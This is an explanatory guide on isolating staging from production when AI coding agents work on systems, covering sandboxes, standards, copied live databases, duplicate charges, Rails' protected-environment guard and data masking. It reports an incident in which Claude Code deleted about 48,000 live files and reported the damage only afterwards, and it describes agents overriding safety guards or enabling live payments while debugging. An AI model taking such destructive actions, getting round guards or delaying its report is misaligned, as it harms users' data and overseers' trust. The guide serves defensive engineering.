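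Sandboxes do not remove the risk of using the wrong key. Stripe warns that opening a sandbox in the Dashboard has no effect on a business's code, because the key in the code determines where each request goes. Someone at the rental firm could be looking at an empty sandbox while the renewal job, using a live key, charges 85 real cards. If staging holds only made-up customers, those charges would probably fail, because the customers' records do not exist in live mode and Stripe accepts its test card numbers only in sandboxes. Copying the live customer table into staging would remove that protection.

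Stripe's control panel has its own version of the rental firm's instruction, a button that deletes all test data. Nobody has to write a condition to identify that data, because Stripe's servers already track which records belong to the sandbox. The deletion is permanent and may include a colleague's half-finished tests.

Polar, a smaller payment company, put its sandbox on a dedicated server instead of building a test mode. It says that it handles money and has to track every movement, so isolating live data from test data seemed safer. Users create a new account in the sandbox, and production tokens do not work there, so a program needs both a different address and a different token to switch between the sandbox and production. Recurrente's *Sandboxes and Test Clocks* describes similar isolation at another provider, where each sandbox also has its own webhook addresses.

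The providers differ on whether a sandbox can email real customers. Stripe's sandboxes do not email customers by default, but a user can manually send an invoice or receipt from one to whatever address the record contains. Polar's sandbox delivers customer emails only to members of the user's own organisation. Polar's rule is better for an agent because the sandbox won't email a real customer whose address has slipped into the test data.

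### Why teams still use flags

Cost is the most obvious reason to separate test from production with a flag instead of a second set of servers. A second set can double a small company's hosting bill, and somebody has to update both sets. A flag takes an afternoon to add. For a firm with one programmer, a well-kept flag may be safer than a neglected second environment.

Sharing settings between test mode and production is less safe, but it helps testing because there is only one set to keep correct. A Stripe sandbox copies the live settings when a user creates it, and after that the two can differ. If the rental firm raises its prices in March and forgets to update the sandbox, its April tests will pass against the old prices.

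Isolation can remove what a team wants to test. A platform on Stripe cannot link its sandbox to the sandboxes of the businesses that take payments through it, and Stripe keeps the old test mode for features that the new sandboxes do not support. Some faults, such as an expired certificate or a wrong address for the haulage company, appear only in production. Sending a flagged test booking through the real system every hour would reveal them within the hour.

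These are good arguments for using flags with a fixed script. The script that makes the hourly booking can delete that booking by its number. An agent writes a new command each time, and it can often change the flag or edit the check that reads it. A flag also does not stop an agent that is mistaken about which system it is on. Flags therefore work well as labels, as switches for emails and as a second limit on deletions, but an agent with permission to delete needs a barrier that it cannot rewrite.

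### A sandbox that answers with live data

Isolation can also vary within one environment. Companies House, the British government's register of companies, lets outside software look up companies and file changes through APIs. A successful test filing on the live system would change a real company's public record, so the agency runs a sandbox with its own addresses and keys. According to Companies House's *API testing*, the sandbox is only partly separate.

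| Function | What happens in the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Creating a test company | Works, and exists only there |
| Filing a change | A mock service returns a status but does not update the test company |
| Searching for companies | Returns data from the live register |
| Streaming and document services | Do not run |

The agency attributes the live search results to processing limitations. This is safe for the register because searching doesn't change it. The agency also lets developers test its read-only services directly against the live system, and reserves the sandbox for filings.

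An agent could still draw the wrong conclusions. Suppose it creates a test company and then searches for it by name. The search covers the live register, so the new company does not appear. The agent may then create it again or decide that its key is faulty. If it files a new address and reads the company's profile, it sees the old address, even though the filing was reported as accepted. An agent that keeps working until the result looks right could easily start looking for the "real" system.

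The sandbox search also shows real companies, which gives the agent good reason to conclude, wrongly, that it is on the live system. No single flag could describe such an environment correctly. The agent's instructions should instead include a list like the table above, with one entry for each function.

### What standards require

Published standards require test and production to be separate. They differ on how strong the barrier must be, and none of the main ones requires separate machines.

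NIST control CM-4(1) requires an organisation to examine changes in a separate test environment before making them in the live one. The separation may be physical, or it may be logical, with software rules keeping the two environments apart on shared equipment. An organisation that chooses logical separation has to determine how strong the mechanism must be. CM-2(6) requires separately managed configurations for test and live systems, also without requiring separate equipment. CM-4(1) does not apply to every system. *Separate Test Environments*, from myctrl.tools, lists it under the "high" baseline, the set of controls for systems whose failure would do the most damage.

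ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard against which companies certify their information security. Its Annex A control 8.31, reproduced in Cloudaware's *8.31 Separation of development, test and production environments*, is a single sentence requiring that these environments be "separated and secured". A companion guide, ISO/IEC 27002, gives more detail, and India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022). Clause 8.31 of the guide leaves each organisation to identify the level of separation it needs and suggests separate virtual or physical environments.

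The guide also recommends environment labels in menus, which help people but not an agent that never opens a menu. It further recommends that no single person be able to change both development and production without prior review and approval, a rule that applies better to agents. An agent that runs under a developer's logins has all of that developer's access, so a firm that follows the rule should apply it to the agent as well.

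Clause 8.31 notes that organisations sometimes deliberately blur the line between test and production, for instance by trying a new version on a small group of real users. It also describes two identical production environments of which only one is live at a time. Their names are an even less reliable guide than usual to which one is live, because the idle copy becomes the live one at the next switch. An agent told to work on the idle copy would then have the wrong target.

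The strictest text applies to payment cards. Requirement 6.5.3 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires access controls to enforce the separation, which may again be logical or physical. Assessors examine the network configuration and access settings as well as the written policy. A configuration flag alone would probably not pass, because it does not control who or what can reach the live system. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments*, a rule for the US state's agencies, is more concrete and requires different logon procedures and passwords for the two environments.

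PCI DSS requirement 6.5.4 separates roles between test and production, but it allows one person in a small team to hold an administrator account in development and a separate, more limited account in production. The same arrangement suits an agent that occasionally has to read live data.

Under Requirement 6.5.6, teams must remove test data and test accounts before a system goes live, because attackers can exploit them. The stated objective is that neither can exist in production. A card system that keeps flagged test records among its live ones seems to conflict with that objective. The rule would also have prohibited the ten trial customers in the rental firm's live database.

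## What a copy of a live database brings with it

Data can also move the other way, from the live system into the test one. Suppose the rental firm has given staging its own server and a login that the live server rejects. The agent is testing the new renewal job there, but the 200 made-up customers all have tidy records, and the fault it is looking for appears only in old, untidy ones. At six in the evening, a programmer copies the live database into staging, planning to delete the copy next week. This is an ad hoc copy, made for a single purpose and outside any procedure that would clean, label or remove it.

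After the data is copied, the staging login still cannot change a row on the live server. But along with facts about customers, the copy contains rows that determine what the program does next, such as whom it emails, which card it charges and which partner it notifies. A staging program that reads these rows will do the same things as the live program, so customers and partners will receive duplicate emails, charges and notifications.

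The copy also includes some settings. The firm's program reads its connection string from the server it runs on, but it keeps the payment key, the mail server and the webhook addresses in a `settings` table so that office staff can change them on a screen. The copy replaces staging's harmless values in that table with the live ones, so of the four settings that made staging a test system, only the connection string is still correct.

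### What is in the copy

A copy of a live database can expose data, cause effects outside the test environment, or leave a person or an agent confused about which system is which. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. For example, if the programmer deletes every customer's name and address, the renewal job can still charge their cards.

| What the copy contains | What an agent or a background job could do with it | Main harm |
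|---|---|---|
| Email addresses and phone numbers | Send a trial message to real customers | Exposure, outward effects |
| Saved payment tokens | Charge real cards, if the live payment key is there too | Outward effects |
| Webhook addresses | Report invented bookings to the haulage company, the insurer and the marketplace | Outward effects |
| Keys and logins in settings tables | Log in to live services as the firm | All three |
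| Queued and scheduled jobs | Repeat work that production is also doing | Outward effects |
| The installation's own identity | Pass for production in dealings with partners | Confusion, outward effects |
| Web addresses and file paths | Open, overwrite or delete live files | All three |

Real email addresses in a copied database are easy to forget because they do no harm until something sends a message. A user on a feature-request page of WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, describes a new developer who copied the live shop without realising that one of its extensions could not recognise a test site. The development site then emailed the shop's customers.

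The same rows expose personal data even if no message goes out. According to guidance from the UK's Ministry of Justice, developers normally have no access to live data, and testing with it may bypass this control. An agent widens the exposure if another company hosts its model, because running `SELECT * FROM customers LIMIT 50` then sends that company the details of 50 customers.

A payment token is a reference that a payment provider issues in place of a card number, so that a shop can charge the same card again. Charging the card also requires a key. If staging still had its test key, the 85 renewals would fail, but the live key is in the same database, so the program can charge the cards.

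Other keys and logins in the copy, such as a working login for `db-live`, can give an agent the access to live systems that a separate database was supposed to prevent. A penetration tester at the security firm Bishop Fox, whose job is to break into clients' systems and report the weaknesses, writes of finding large amounts of production data in test or staging systems at least three times in a year. The tester has also found credentials for production servers. This is one person's experience, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

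Less obviously, a copied database also carries the identity of the live installation. Many programs store their own web address, their licence number or the number by which partners recognise them. If the online marketplace identifies the rental firm by a shop number in the `settings` table, it cannot distinguish staging from production. When the agent marks an excavator as rented in staging, the marketplace may withdraw the real excavator even though it is still available. The program also uses its stored web address to build links, so a page in staging may link to the live booking form. An agent that follows that link moves to production without changing any setting.

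Copied file paths can lead to the loss of live files. Databases often store the location of a large file instead of the file itself, and the rental firm keeps its signed contracts this way. Suppose the agent deletes booking 48211 in staging. The program removes the row from the staging database and deletes the file at the stored location, `rental-files/contracts/48211.pdf`. That location is in live storage, where the copied storage key works. The live database still lists the booking, but the contract is gone, and restoring the staging database will not bring it back.

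### A night with two schedulers

A copy of a live database can cause harm even after the agent has finished its work, because scheduled jobs in staging act on the copied data. Suppose the live scheduler runs at two in the morning and charges 85 renewals at 40 euros each, for a total of 3,400 euros. The staging scheduler reads the same 85 rows, uses the same tokens and live key, and charges another 3,400 euros. The reminder queue is also a table in the database, so production and staging both send the same 340 emails, and customers receive 680.

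The live database shows one payment from each of the 85 customers, so nothing looks wrong there. The second payments are recorded only in the staging database, which a programmer may overwrite in the morning with a fresh copy. The firm would have to work out the refunds from the payment provider's list, the only place that shows all 170 charges.

A thorough agent could do more damage, because it may restore the copy and rerun the renewal job to repeat a test under the same conditions. Each restoration makes the 85 renewals due again, so three runs could charge customers 10,200 euros on top of the 3,400 they actually owe.

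The potential charges also grow while the copy sits unused. If about 85 renewals fall due every night and the copy sits on a switched-off server for ten days, about 850 renewals will be overdue when somebody starts the server. A scheduler that catches up on missed work will then charge about 34,000 euros. LifterLMS, which makes software for selling online courses, warns of a related problem on live sites, where turning the software's staging mode on and then off again can lead to missed or "catch up" payments.

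### When the payment provider catches the duplicate

Payment providers designed their protection against duplicate charges for interrupted payments, not for copied databases. A program that loses its connection during a payment cannot tell whether the charge went through. To make retries safe, it attaches a unique label, called an idempotency key, to the original request and sends the same key with any retry. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company's older interface, API v1, saves the first response under that key and returns it for later requests with the same key instead of repeating the operation.

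Charges made from the copy are therefore harmless only if staging sends the same keys as production, which depends on how the renewal job generates those keys.

| How the job makes its keys | When staging's job runs | What happens to the 85 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Draws a random key just before each charge | At any time | Customers pay twice, 3,400 euros too much |
| Draws a random key when it queues the renewal and stores it, before the copy | Same night | Customers pay once |
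| Builds the key from the subscription number and the month | Same night | Customers pay once |
| Uses either kind of repeatable key | After the provider has discarded the keys | Customers pay twice |

Stripe suggests random idempotency keys, which are the right choice for a single program that retries its own requests. If two programs each generate their own keys, the keys will never match. However, both programs will have any key that the job stored before six o'clock, because the copy includes it.

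The protection also expires. Stripe can discard a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats any reuse as a new request. At Chargebee, a subscription billing service, the window is 30 minutes. If the rental firm used Chargebee and staging's job ran an hour after production's, the customers would pay twice even if both jobs sent the same keys.

Matching keys can cause a different problem, because the agent is in staging to test a changed renewal job. Suppose the new version adds an insurance fee of 5 euros and runs at one o'clock, an hour before the live job. Stripe charges 85 customers 45 euros each. At two o'clock, the live job sends the same keys with an amount of 40 euros, and Stripe returns an error because the amount differs from the first request. The customers have paid 3,825 euros, 425 too much, and the live system lists all 85 renewals as failed.

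The firm's mail server compares nothing, so the reminders go out twice in every one of these cases.

### Software that recognises a copy

It is safer for the program to detect that it is running on a copy and never send the charge. WooCommerce Subscriptions, an extension that takes recurring payments for online shops, tries to do this. According to WooCommerce's *How Subscriptions Handles Staging Sites and Migrations*, the extension records the site's web address when an administrator first activates it and later compares that address with the current one. If they differ, as they do on a copy at a new address, the extension switches to staging mode and stops automatic payments and subscription emails.

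The extension stores the recorded address in an obscured form, presumably because people who copy a WordPress site often replace the old address with the new one throughout the database. That replacement would also change a plain record, and the mismatch would disappear.

If the rental firm's program had such a check, staging would not attempt any of the 85 renewals, but it might still send the 340 reminders. WooCommerce's staging mode blocks only subscription emails, so WordPress itself, the main shop software and other extensions may still send theirs. *Safe Staging*, the description of an add-on that blocks both emails and payments on copies, warns that a cloned shop will otherwise send emails and take payments automatically. WooCommerce's staging mode also still runs scheduled events, but without payments or emails, so a subscription can expire on its usual date. This may confuse an agent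 that left it active the day before.

The extension does not detect every copy. If a team moves the database to another server and keeps the same domain name, the addresses match and the extension stays in live mode. WooCommerce warns that the old site will then keep taking real recurring payments until someone shuts it down properly. If the team first activates the extension on a staging site, the extension records that site as the live one. An administrator can also switch a staging site to live mode by clicking "Enable Automatic Payments" in the warning notice. An agent with administrator access that has been asked to find out why renewals fail has an obvious reason to click it.

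The check can also mistake the live site for a copy. A shop that customers can reach both with and without "www" has two addresses, and WooCommerce says its renewals may go unpaid. In a support thread that angelicamf91 started about a different subscription extension, emails to a live shop's customers had stopped because one line in a settings file labelled the shop as a development site. Automatic renewals would have stopped too, but the shop billed every two months and none had come due yet.

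### The copied environment marker

Ruby on Rails, a widely used framework for building websites, guards against a different danger, the deletion of a live database. BigBinary, a software consultancy, reports that customers of the hosting company Heroku had wiped production data so often that Heroku engineer Richard Schneeman proposed a remedy. Since version 5, Rails has stored the environment's name in the database itself, in a table called `ar_internal_metadata`.

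Before certain destructive commands, such as deleting the database or reloading its structure, Rails reads the environment name stored in the database. APIdock's *check_protected_environments!* shows that Rails refuses to continue if that name is on a protected list. If the name is not on the list but differs from the environment the program is running in, Rails refuses with a different error. This check works well against a wrong connection string because the name comes from the database the program has actually opened.

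A full copy includes that table. After the rental firm's programmer fills staging from production, a Rails program there would find the word `production` in it and refuse to delete the copy. *We fix ActiveRecord::ProtectedEnvironmentError in the local environment* describes how its writer imported a backup of a live database onto a local machine, later tried to delete it, and got a message about a destructive action against the "production" database.

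The refusal includes instructions for overriding it. According to rdoc.info's *Exception*, which reproduces the code behind the message, users who are sure should run the same command again with `DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK=1`. That is reasonable advice on a copy, but the message is identical on the real production database. A programmer who has correctly overridden the check twenty times on copies has little reason to read the message the next time. An agent usually responds to an error by trying to fix it, and this error text supplies the override. If the team adds the override to a script or to the agent's standing instructions, Rails no longer performs the check.

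Some people find the guard a nuisance. Ruby Toolbox's *Stub Protected Environments* lists an add-on that only switches off the guard, which its developers call "extremely obtrusive". The add-on has had no release for over three years, so it is weak evidence of current habits. GitLab's *Disable protected env check for schema load task* records a more considered decision to turn off the guard for one task, after a change in Rails 7 blocked that task on production.

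Correcting the label is better than overriding the guard. Hashrocket, another consultancy, recommends `rails db:environment:set`, which replaces the stored name with that of the current environment. If the programmer runs this command right after making the copy, a later refusal will again be a sign that a command is aimed at production. The command needs the same care as any other write, because running it from staging with a live connection string would label the production database as staging and remove its protection.

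Copying in the opposite direction has the same effect. Another user on WooCommerce's feature-request page was building a new version of a shop on the development site and planned to copy it to the live site. If the rental firm did this with a Rails program, the live database would carry the word `staging`. If a staging program then opened that database by mistake, the names would match and the guard would let the program delete everything.

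During the debate over the Rails design, *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases* suggested comparing the connection's settings with those of the protected environments instead, and asking the user to confirm before going ahead. Copying the data does not copy those settings, so the copy would not trigger a false alarm. But a test machine would need production's connection details to make the comparison, and an agent could answer yes to the prompt.

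### Links that look like copies

Changes to a copy of a database don't affect the original, but changes made through a link do. The two can look identical on the screen, and mistaking one for the other is dangerous. Suppose the programmer tries to make staging safe by replacing all 12,000 email addresses with dummy ones. That is sensible if staging holds a copy, but if it is linked to the live customer table, the firm loses every customer's address.

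IT Brew's *When a test platform fails* reports a case from Rob Forbes, a former security architect. A major retailer had connected a test platform for customer logins to its production databases, so changes in the test platform "rippled down into the production environment". The retailer had not intended to use live customer data in the test platform.

A copy can also contain links, as the rental firm's file paths do. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the project analysed historical stock-options data, and the agent was rebuilding a test environment.

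*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives the fullest account. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project's folders. The existing script could not do this in place, so the agent wrote its own to remove the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions and erased the contents of the folders they led to, but left the junctions themselves in place.

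The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believed the other 48,218 belonged to the live project. If so, about 87% of the deleted files were outside the folder that the agent meant to remove. The agent had chosen the right folder, so checking the folder's name would not have revealed a problem. The script also damaged the project's local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent did not report that it had broken something until the script had finished.

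All of this rests on one person's account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer has since deleted the post. SC Media UK drew its report from TechRadar, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of how many files were lost. The explanation is still plausible and deserves more trust than the numbers, since a cleanup script that treats junctions as ordinary folders would behave this way.

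### Copies that outlive their purpose

The rental firm's programmer plans to delete the copy next week. Nothing in the system enforces that plan, and the copy causes no problems that would remind anyone to delete it.

Offerz, a Swiss online shop for gift cards and vouchers, had a copy of real orders from January 2026 in a test environment. Lazzaroni (2026) reports in *Offerz* that intruders got in during the night of 7 October, about nine months later, and that the company noticed on the morning of 9 October. The copy included the names, postal and email addresses, mobile numbers and IP addresses of about 115,000 customers, and the intruders could reach it without entering the live shop. According to Netzwoche's *Offerz wird Opfer eines Hackerangriffs* (2026), it is unclear whether they took the data, but the company assumes that they did.

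A forgotten copy can also mislead the people who investigate a leak. After customers of the British retailer Kiddicare received suspicious text messages, the company's first internal check suggested nobody had broken into its systems. ITPro's *794,000 Kiddicare customer details stolen in data breach* reports that an outside security firm then pointed to a test site that had been in use since 2015. Up to 794,000 customers' names, addresses and telephone numbers had leaked from it.

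A copy can also leave the organisation that holds the original. *Breach Case 4* (Sanson, 2017), written for New Zealand's privacy regulator, describes two near misses in which software developers took clients' data back to their own offices for testing. Hackers broke into one developer's system. The other developer forgot to delete the data and uploaded it to a public website with the finished software.

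Large firms have this problem too. DataRidge's *Passkeys Won't Save You From a Leaky Test Environment*, a post on a site about data-protection software, reports that an intruder reached a test environment at the Japanese broker Rakuten Securities on 11 November 2026. The intruder may have taken personal and financial details from about 4.47 million accounts. The post does not explain how the data got there. IT Brew cites a survey of 250 organisations by the software company Perforce, in which 86% allowed exceptions to their data rules outside production.

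A copy gets worse in some ways as it ages. If a customer asks the rental firm in March to erase their details, the firm deletes them from the live database, but a copy made in January still has them. Agents can also make more copies. Before a risky change, an agent may save the customer table as `customers_backup_2` and leave it there when the task ends.

A copy is hard to clean up later because it looks like a live database. Suppose that next year the firm asks an agent to remove databases that nobody uses. The agent opens the forgotten copy and finds records of 12,000 real customers, live keys and perhaps a `production` marker. A careful agent would leave the copy alone on that evidence.

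## Choosing test data and preparing a copy

The rental firm's programmer copied the records of 12,000 real customers into staging to find a fault that appears only in old, untidy records. The programmer might have found the fault by counting the oddities in the live database, such as customers with no email address, two active subscriptions or a contract dated 29 February, and then adding twenty invented customers with the same oddities to the 200 already in staging. No personal data would have left production, and there would have been no copy to clean or delete.

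This works only if the team can guess which oddities matter. If nobody can, a copy of the live data may be the quickest way to find out.

### How much realism a test needs

Staging can use invented data, a masked subset of production data, a full masked copy, or a full unmasked copy. Each option makes staging more like production than the one before it, but also takes more work to protect. Masking replaces personal or secret values with harmless ones of the same form, such as a made-up email address for a real one.

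Full copies are easiest to justify when an agent has to search. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, built agents to handle its own employees' IT problems and tested them in three full copies. These agents retrieve records and help articles that seem relevant, then base their answers on them. A small test set can hide errors that appear after release. The right article may rank first among 50 because no other is similar, but a set of 50,000 would include outdated versions and near-duplicates that the agent could retrieve instead. In Salesforce's *Behind The Scenes*, the IT director Harini Woopalanchi gives the examples of a user with a very long transaction history and a help article with many versions.

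However, Salesforce masked personal data and sensitive project records in all three copies, so its experience supports using full-size copies but not unmasked ones. The argument for full size is also partly a sales pitch, because Salesforce sells both the copies and the masking tool. Neither article compares the results with those from a smaller data set. Woopalanchi's team ran its first agent experiments in existing test sandboxes, and could generate artificial data where real records were too sensitive or unavailable.

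| What the test checks | Data that is enough |
|---|---|
| Whether renewals charge the right amount on the right day | Invented customers with awkward dates and expired cards |
| Whether the agent stops when it lacks a permission | Invented data |
| Whether a link to a partner works | Invented data and the partner's test service |
| Whether the system stays fast under load | Invented data in realistic amounts, with realistic extremes |
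| Whether a database change works on ten years of records | A full masked copy that keeps gaps and odd values |
| Whether a search finds the right record among many | A full masked copy |

A load test needs a lot of data, but the data doesn't have to come from real people. *Command-line interface (CLI)*, from the documentation for the business-management system Odoo, describes a `populate` command that multiplies existing records by a chosen factor and varies the fields that have to be unique. The rental firm could use it to turn its 200 invented customers into 12,000. But if each invented customer has about four bookings, the test won't show how the booking page behaves for the one builder who has 9,000 unless somebody adds that builder by hand.

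A masked subset exposes fewer people, but it may miss the fault. If 12 of the firm's 12,000 customer records have the defect that breaks the renewal job, a random sample of 500 will miss all 12 about 60% of the time, since (1 − 500/12,000)¹² ≈ 0.6. Choosing customers by feature is better, for example by taking every customer from before 2015. The subset also has to include each chosen customer's bookings and invoices, or the program will fail for reasons unrelated to the test.

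A copy can also omit the data entirely. In Power Platform, Microsoft's tools for building business applications, a "customizations and schemas only" copy keeps the structure, settings and user accounts but leaves the tables of customers, orders and invoices empty. In Microsoft's example, a company chooses this option because some of its developers are outside contractors who must not see the sales department's personal data.

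Very few tests need a customer's real name or telephone number. One exception is testing software that finds duplicate customers by their misspelled names, because masking usually removes the misspellings.

### What the rules allow

The UK Ministry of Justice's *Using Live Data for Testing purposes* bans live data from tests by default. An exception needs a business case approved by the ministry's chief information security officer, the system's assurer and the person responsible for the data. The team must also do a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people in the data. The guidance requires the same protection for test data as for live data, because test data can reveal how the system works.

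Article 5 of the GDPR, the European data protection law that the UK kept in its own version, requires organisations to collect personal data for stated purposes and to use no more than those purposes need. The GDPR has no rule specific to test data, but the ministry considers it highly likely that simply testing with live data would break the law. It also reports a less strict view from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, that a team may test with live or dummy data if it complies with the law, though dummy data may be preferable because it carries no risk to anyone. In practice, to test with live data, the rental firm would have to explain why invented customers were not enough.

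NIST control SA-3(2) is more permissive. As reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SA-3(2) Use Of Live Or Operational Data*, it requires an organisation to approve, document and control any use of live data in pre-production environments, and to protect the test environment at the same level as the live data inside it. Some older policies cite this rule as SA-15(9), a number that NIST has withdrawn, according to Cloudaware's *SA-15(9) Development Process, Standards, and Tools*. An Australian government rule in myctrl.tools' *ISM-1420* allows production data in a test environment only if the test and production environments are equally secure. The IRS, the US tax authority, requires specific authorisation before an agency tests with live federal tax data.

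For payment cards, requirement 6.5.5 of PCI DSS version 4.0.1 (6.4.3 in version 3.2.1) bars teams from using live card numbers before production unless the test environment belongs to the cardholder data environment and meets every PCI DSS requirement that applies there (WithPCI, *Requirement 6.5.5*). The cardholder data environment is the part of a company's systems that handles card data. An expired card's number is not safe for testing, because banks often reissue the same number with a new expiry date, according to the official guidance summarised in The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.5.5*.

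These rules mostly protect data from being seen and do little to stop tests from affecting outside systems. Requirement 6.5.5 covers card numbers, so it probably does not cover the rental firm's payment tokens. The Ministry of Justice comes closest to preventing outside effects, since its risk assessment has to cover connected services, including Bacs, the British system for bank payments.

The rules also depend on somebody knowing about the copy. *PM-25*, the security company UpGuard's guide to NIST's control on minimising personal data in tests, identifies the lack of any formal policy as the most common failure. Teams copy production data when they need it, and nobody records what the copy contains or who allowed it.

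### Preparing the copy, in order

If a copy is necessary, the preparation should run as a single script, so that a programmer in a hurry at six in the evening has no reason to skip a step. To neutralise a copied database is to remove or disable whatever in it could cause an outward effect. The order is:

1. Restore the copy into a network with no route out, and keep the program and all its background jobs stopped.
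2. Neutralise the copy by emptying the queues, switching off the schedules and removing webhook addresses and live keys.
3. Mask the personal data.
4. Give the program new keys and logins that work only on test services.
5. Change the environment marker and the installation's own identity.
6. Check the result by starting the jobs while the network is still closed.
7. Open only the connections that the test needs, and then admit the agent.
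8. Schedule the deletion of the copy.

Suppose the rental firm starts the jobs too early. The restore finishes at six o'clock, and the staging server automatically restarts the program, which sends 20 reminders a minute. The programmer runs the neutralising script at ten past six. By then 200 customers have received a duplicate reminder, and the script deletes the 140 still in the queue. Every later check passes because the queue is empty and the webhooks are gone. The 200 reminders marked as sent look the same as those that production sent before the copy.

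This can happen without anyone starting the jobs. On an Odoo server, the background workers serve every available database unless an administrator limits them to specific ones. If the programmer restores a copy onto a server where Odoo is already running, those workers may start running the copy's jobs before the programmer types the next command.

The closed network gives the masking script time to finish. It also stops the test system from collecting incoming mail. Coopdevs' *Archiving Mail Servers* warns that production loses messages when a test copy of Odoo fetches them from a live mailbox. If a customer table in the copy is actually a link to the live one, the script gets a connection error instead of overwriting 12,000 real addresses.

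Scheduled jobs in the copy need to be switched off even if the live keys have been removed. In the forum post *Removing Scheduled Jobs After Clone*, an Oracle customer describes jobs that were copied to a test system without their credentials. The jobs still run on schedule and fail, and some of the failure notices go to end users.

Neutralising comes before masking because masking edits almost every customer record, and an edit can trigger actions outside the test environment. Suppose the firm's program sends a security notice to the old address whenever a customer's email address changes. A masking script that works through the program would queue 12,000 notices to real people, and the closed network would hold them back only until somebody opened it. Switching off the notices first prevents this, as does masking with database commands that bypass the program.

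The new keys come after masking because they reconnect the copy to outside services. The payment provider's test mode can't charge anybody, but it would still receive real customers' names and addresses if the copy contained them. This step also has to cover links between a company's own systems. Oracle's *Actions Required after Sandbox Creation or Refresh* warns that a test copy of its project software includes the settings for the customer's live accounting system, and that leaving those credentials in place can corrupt the live accounts. Staff passwords also need replacing, since the copy accepts the same ones as production.

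The script changes the environment marker late because people and programs take it as permission to treat the database as disposable. If the script fails during masking, the half-cleaned copy should not already be marked `staging`. One Odoo user, Van Loon, had moved a database by hand and found that Odoo marks a neutralised copy with the setting `database.is_neutralized`. Van Loon was about to add the setting manually, which would have changed only the label, but then asked whether the database was actually neutralised.

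Odoo strongly advises anyone who duplicates a database on their own server to give the copy a new identifier, because Odoo's servers use the identifier to recognise the customer.

A search for leftover real addresses is a good first check, but it finds only what the programmer thought to look for. Running the jobs inside the closed network can reveal the rest. If the firewall's log shows an attempt to reach the online marketplace, the script has missed a webhook, perhaps in a feature that a former colleague added years ago. The programmer adds it to the script and starts again from a fresh restore, because the failed run may have changed the data.

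The copy's own schedules are now off, so its deletion has to be scheduled outside it. The Ministry of Justice requires teams to erase test data as soon as testing ends, and Odoo's older documentation describes duplicates on its hosted service that expire automatically after 15 days. A fixed limit like Odoo's is safer than a reminder to the programmer, who may have moved to another project.

### Why masking can fail

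Masking can leave enough detail to identify somebody. Suppose the rental firm replaces every name, address and telephone number but keeps postcodes and rental dates, because the renewal job uses them. One record now reads:

| Customer | Postcode | Rental | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 7731 | 6020 | 20-tonne excavator, 3 to 7 March | 4,100 euros |

Sixty customers share the postcode, four of them rented an excavator that year, and only one had one in the first week of March. A neighbour who saw the excavator in the drive can work out who Customer 7731 is, and can then read about the unpaid bill and every other rental. Data that somebody can link to a person in this way still counts as personal data under the GDPR.

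The firm could move each customer's dates by a random number of days and shorten the postcodes. This makes the records harder to link to customers, but it may also remove the fault the test is meant to find. If the renewal job fails only for contracts that began on 29 February, it will pass the test on a copy with shifted dates. A fault caused by missing email addresses will also go undetected if the masking script fills them in. The script should therefore keep empty fields empty and preserve odd lengths and characters, and the team should decide for each test which dates must stay exact.

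Some methods of hiding data are easy to reverse. Odoo's `obfuscate` command scrambles chosen fields with a password, and anyone with the password can restore them. Odoo warns that the command is not a safe way to anonymise data for outsiders, partly because images, PDF attachments and amounts may remain readable. Replacing a telephone number with a fixed code computed from it is also weak, because a computer can calculate the code for every possible number and find the match.

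A masking script can also overlook a whole group of people. SAP's *Onboardee Emails Not Anonymized After Instance Refresh* describes a test copy of the company's personnel software that kept new recruits' real email addresses after a refresh from production, and then sent them emails. Firms usually list the columns to mask, which fails whenever a programmer adds a column and forgets to update the list. Listing the columns that may stay unmasked is safer, because a forgotten column is then masked rather than exposed. Free-text notes and attached files need a separate decision because they can contain anything, and the firm can leave them out of most tests.

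### What three products do after a copy

Odoo, Salesforce and Power Platform all carry out parts of this procedure automatically, by different methods.

| Product | What it switches off or changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Odoo, `neutralize` command | Outgoing email, scheduled jobs, payment and delivery services, bank connections | Personal data, attachments, custom features without their own instructions |
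| Salesforce sandbox | Most email, staff email addresses, the installation's identifier | Customers' email addresses, some settings for outside connections |
| Power Platform, full copy | Ordinary users' access, background operations | All copied data, custom code that runs immediately, some queued posts |

Odoo has a command that overwrites values in the copy. *Copying Production Odoo to Staging Without Emailing Your Customers* (Apengu, 2026) explains from the source code how it works. Odoo consists of modules, one for each feature. For each installed module, the command looks for a file called `neutralize.sql` and runs the database commands in it. The central file deactivates the mail servers and adds a fake one, so that Odoo can't fall back on a live server named in its startup settings. It also replaces webhook addresses and stops every scheduled job except one that cleans up the database.

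If a module has no such file, Odoo skips it without a warning, so the rental firm's own connection to the haulage company would stay live unless the firm's programmer had written the file. Actions that run custom code when somebody creates or edits a record also stay active, and an agent in staging creates and edits records all day. To find such gaps, Apengu recommends running the command with `--stdout`, which prints the database commands without applying them, and comparing the modules in the output with the installed ones. Apengu writes for a hosting company that sells automatic neutralising, but readers can check these statements against Odoo's public code.

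Odoo's documentation is less clear about when neutralising happens. According to *Neutralized database*, every testing database is neutralised and carries a red banner. But on the command line, loading or duplicating a database neutralises it only if the user adds `--neutralize`. Restoring a backup with PostgreSQL's own tools bypasses Odoo.

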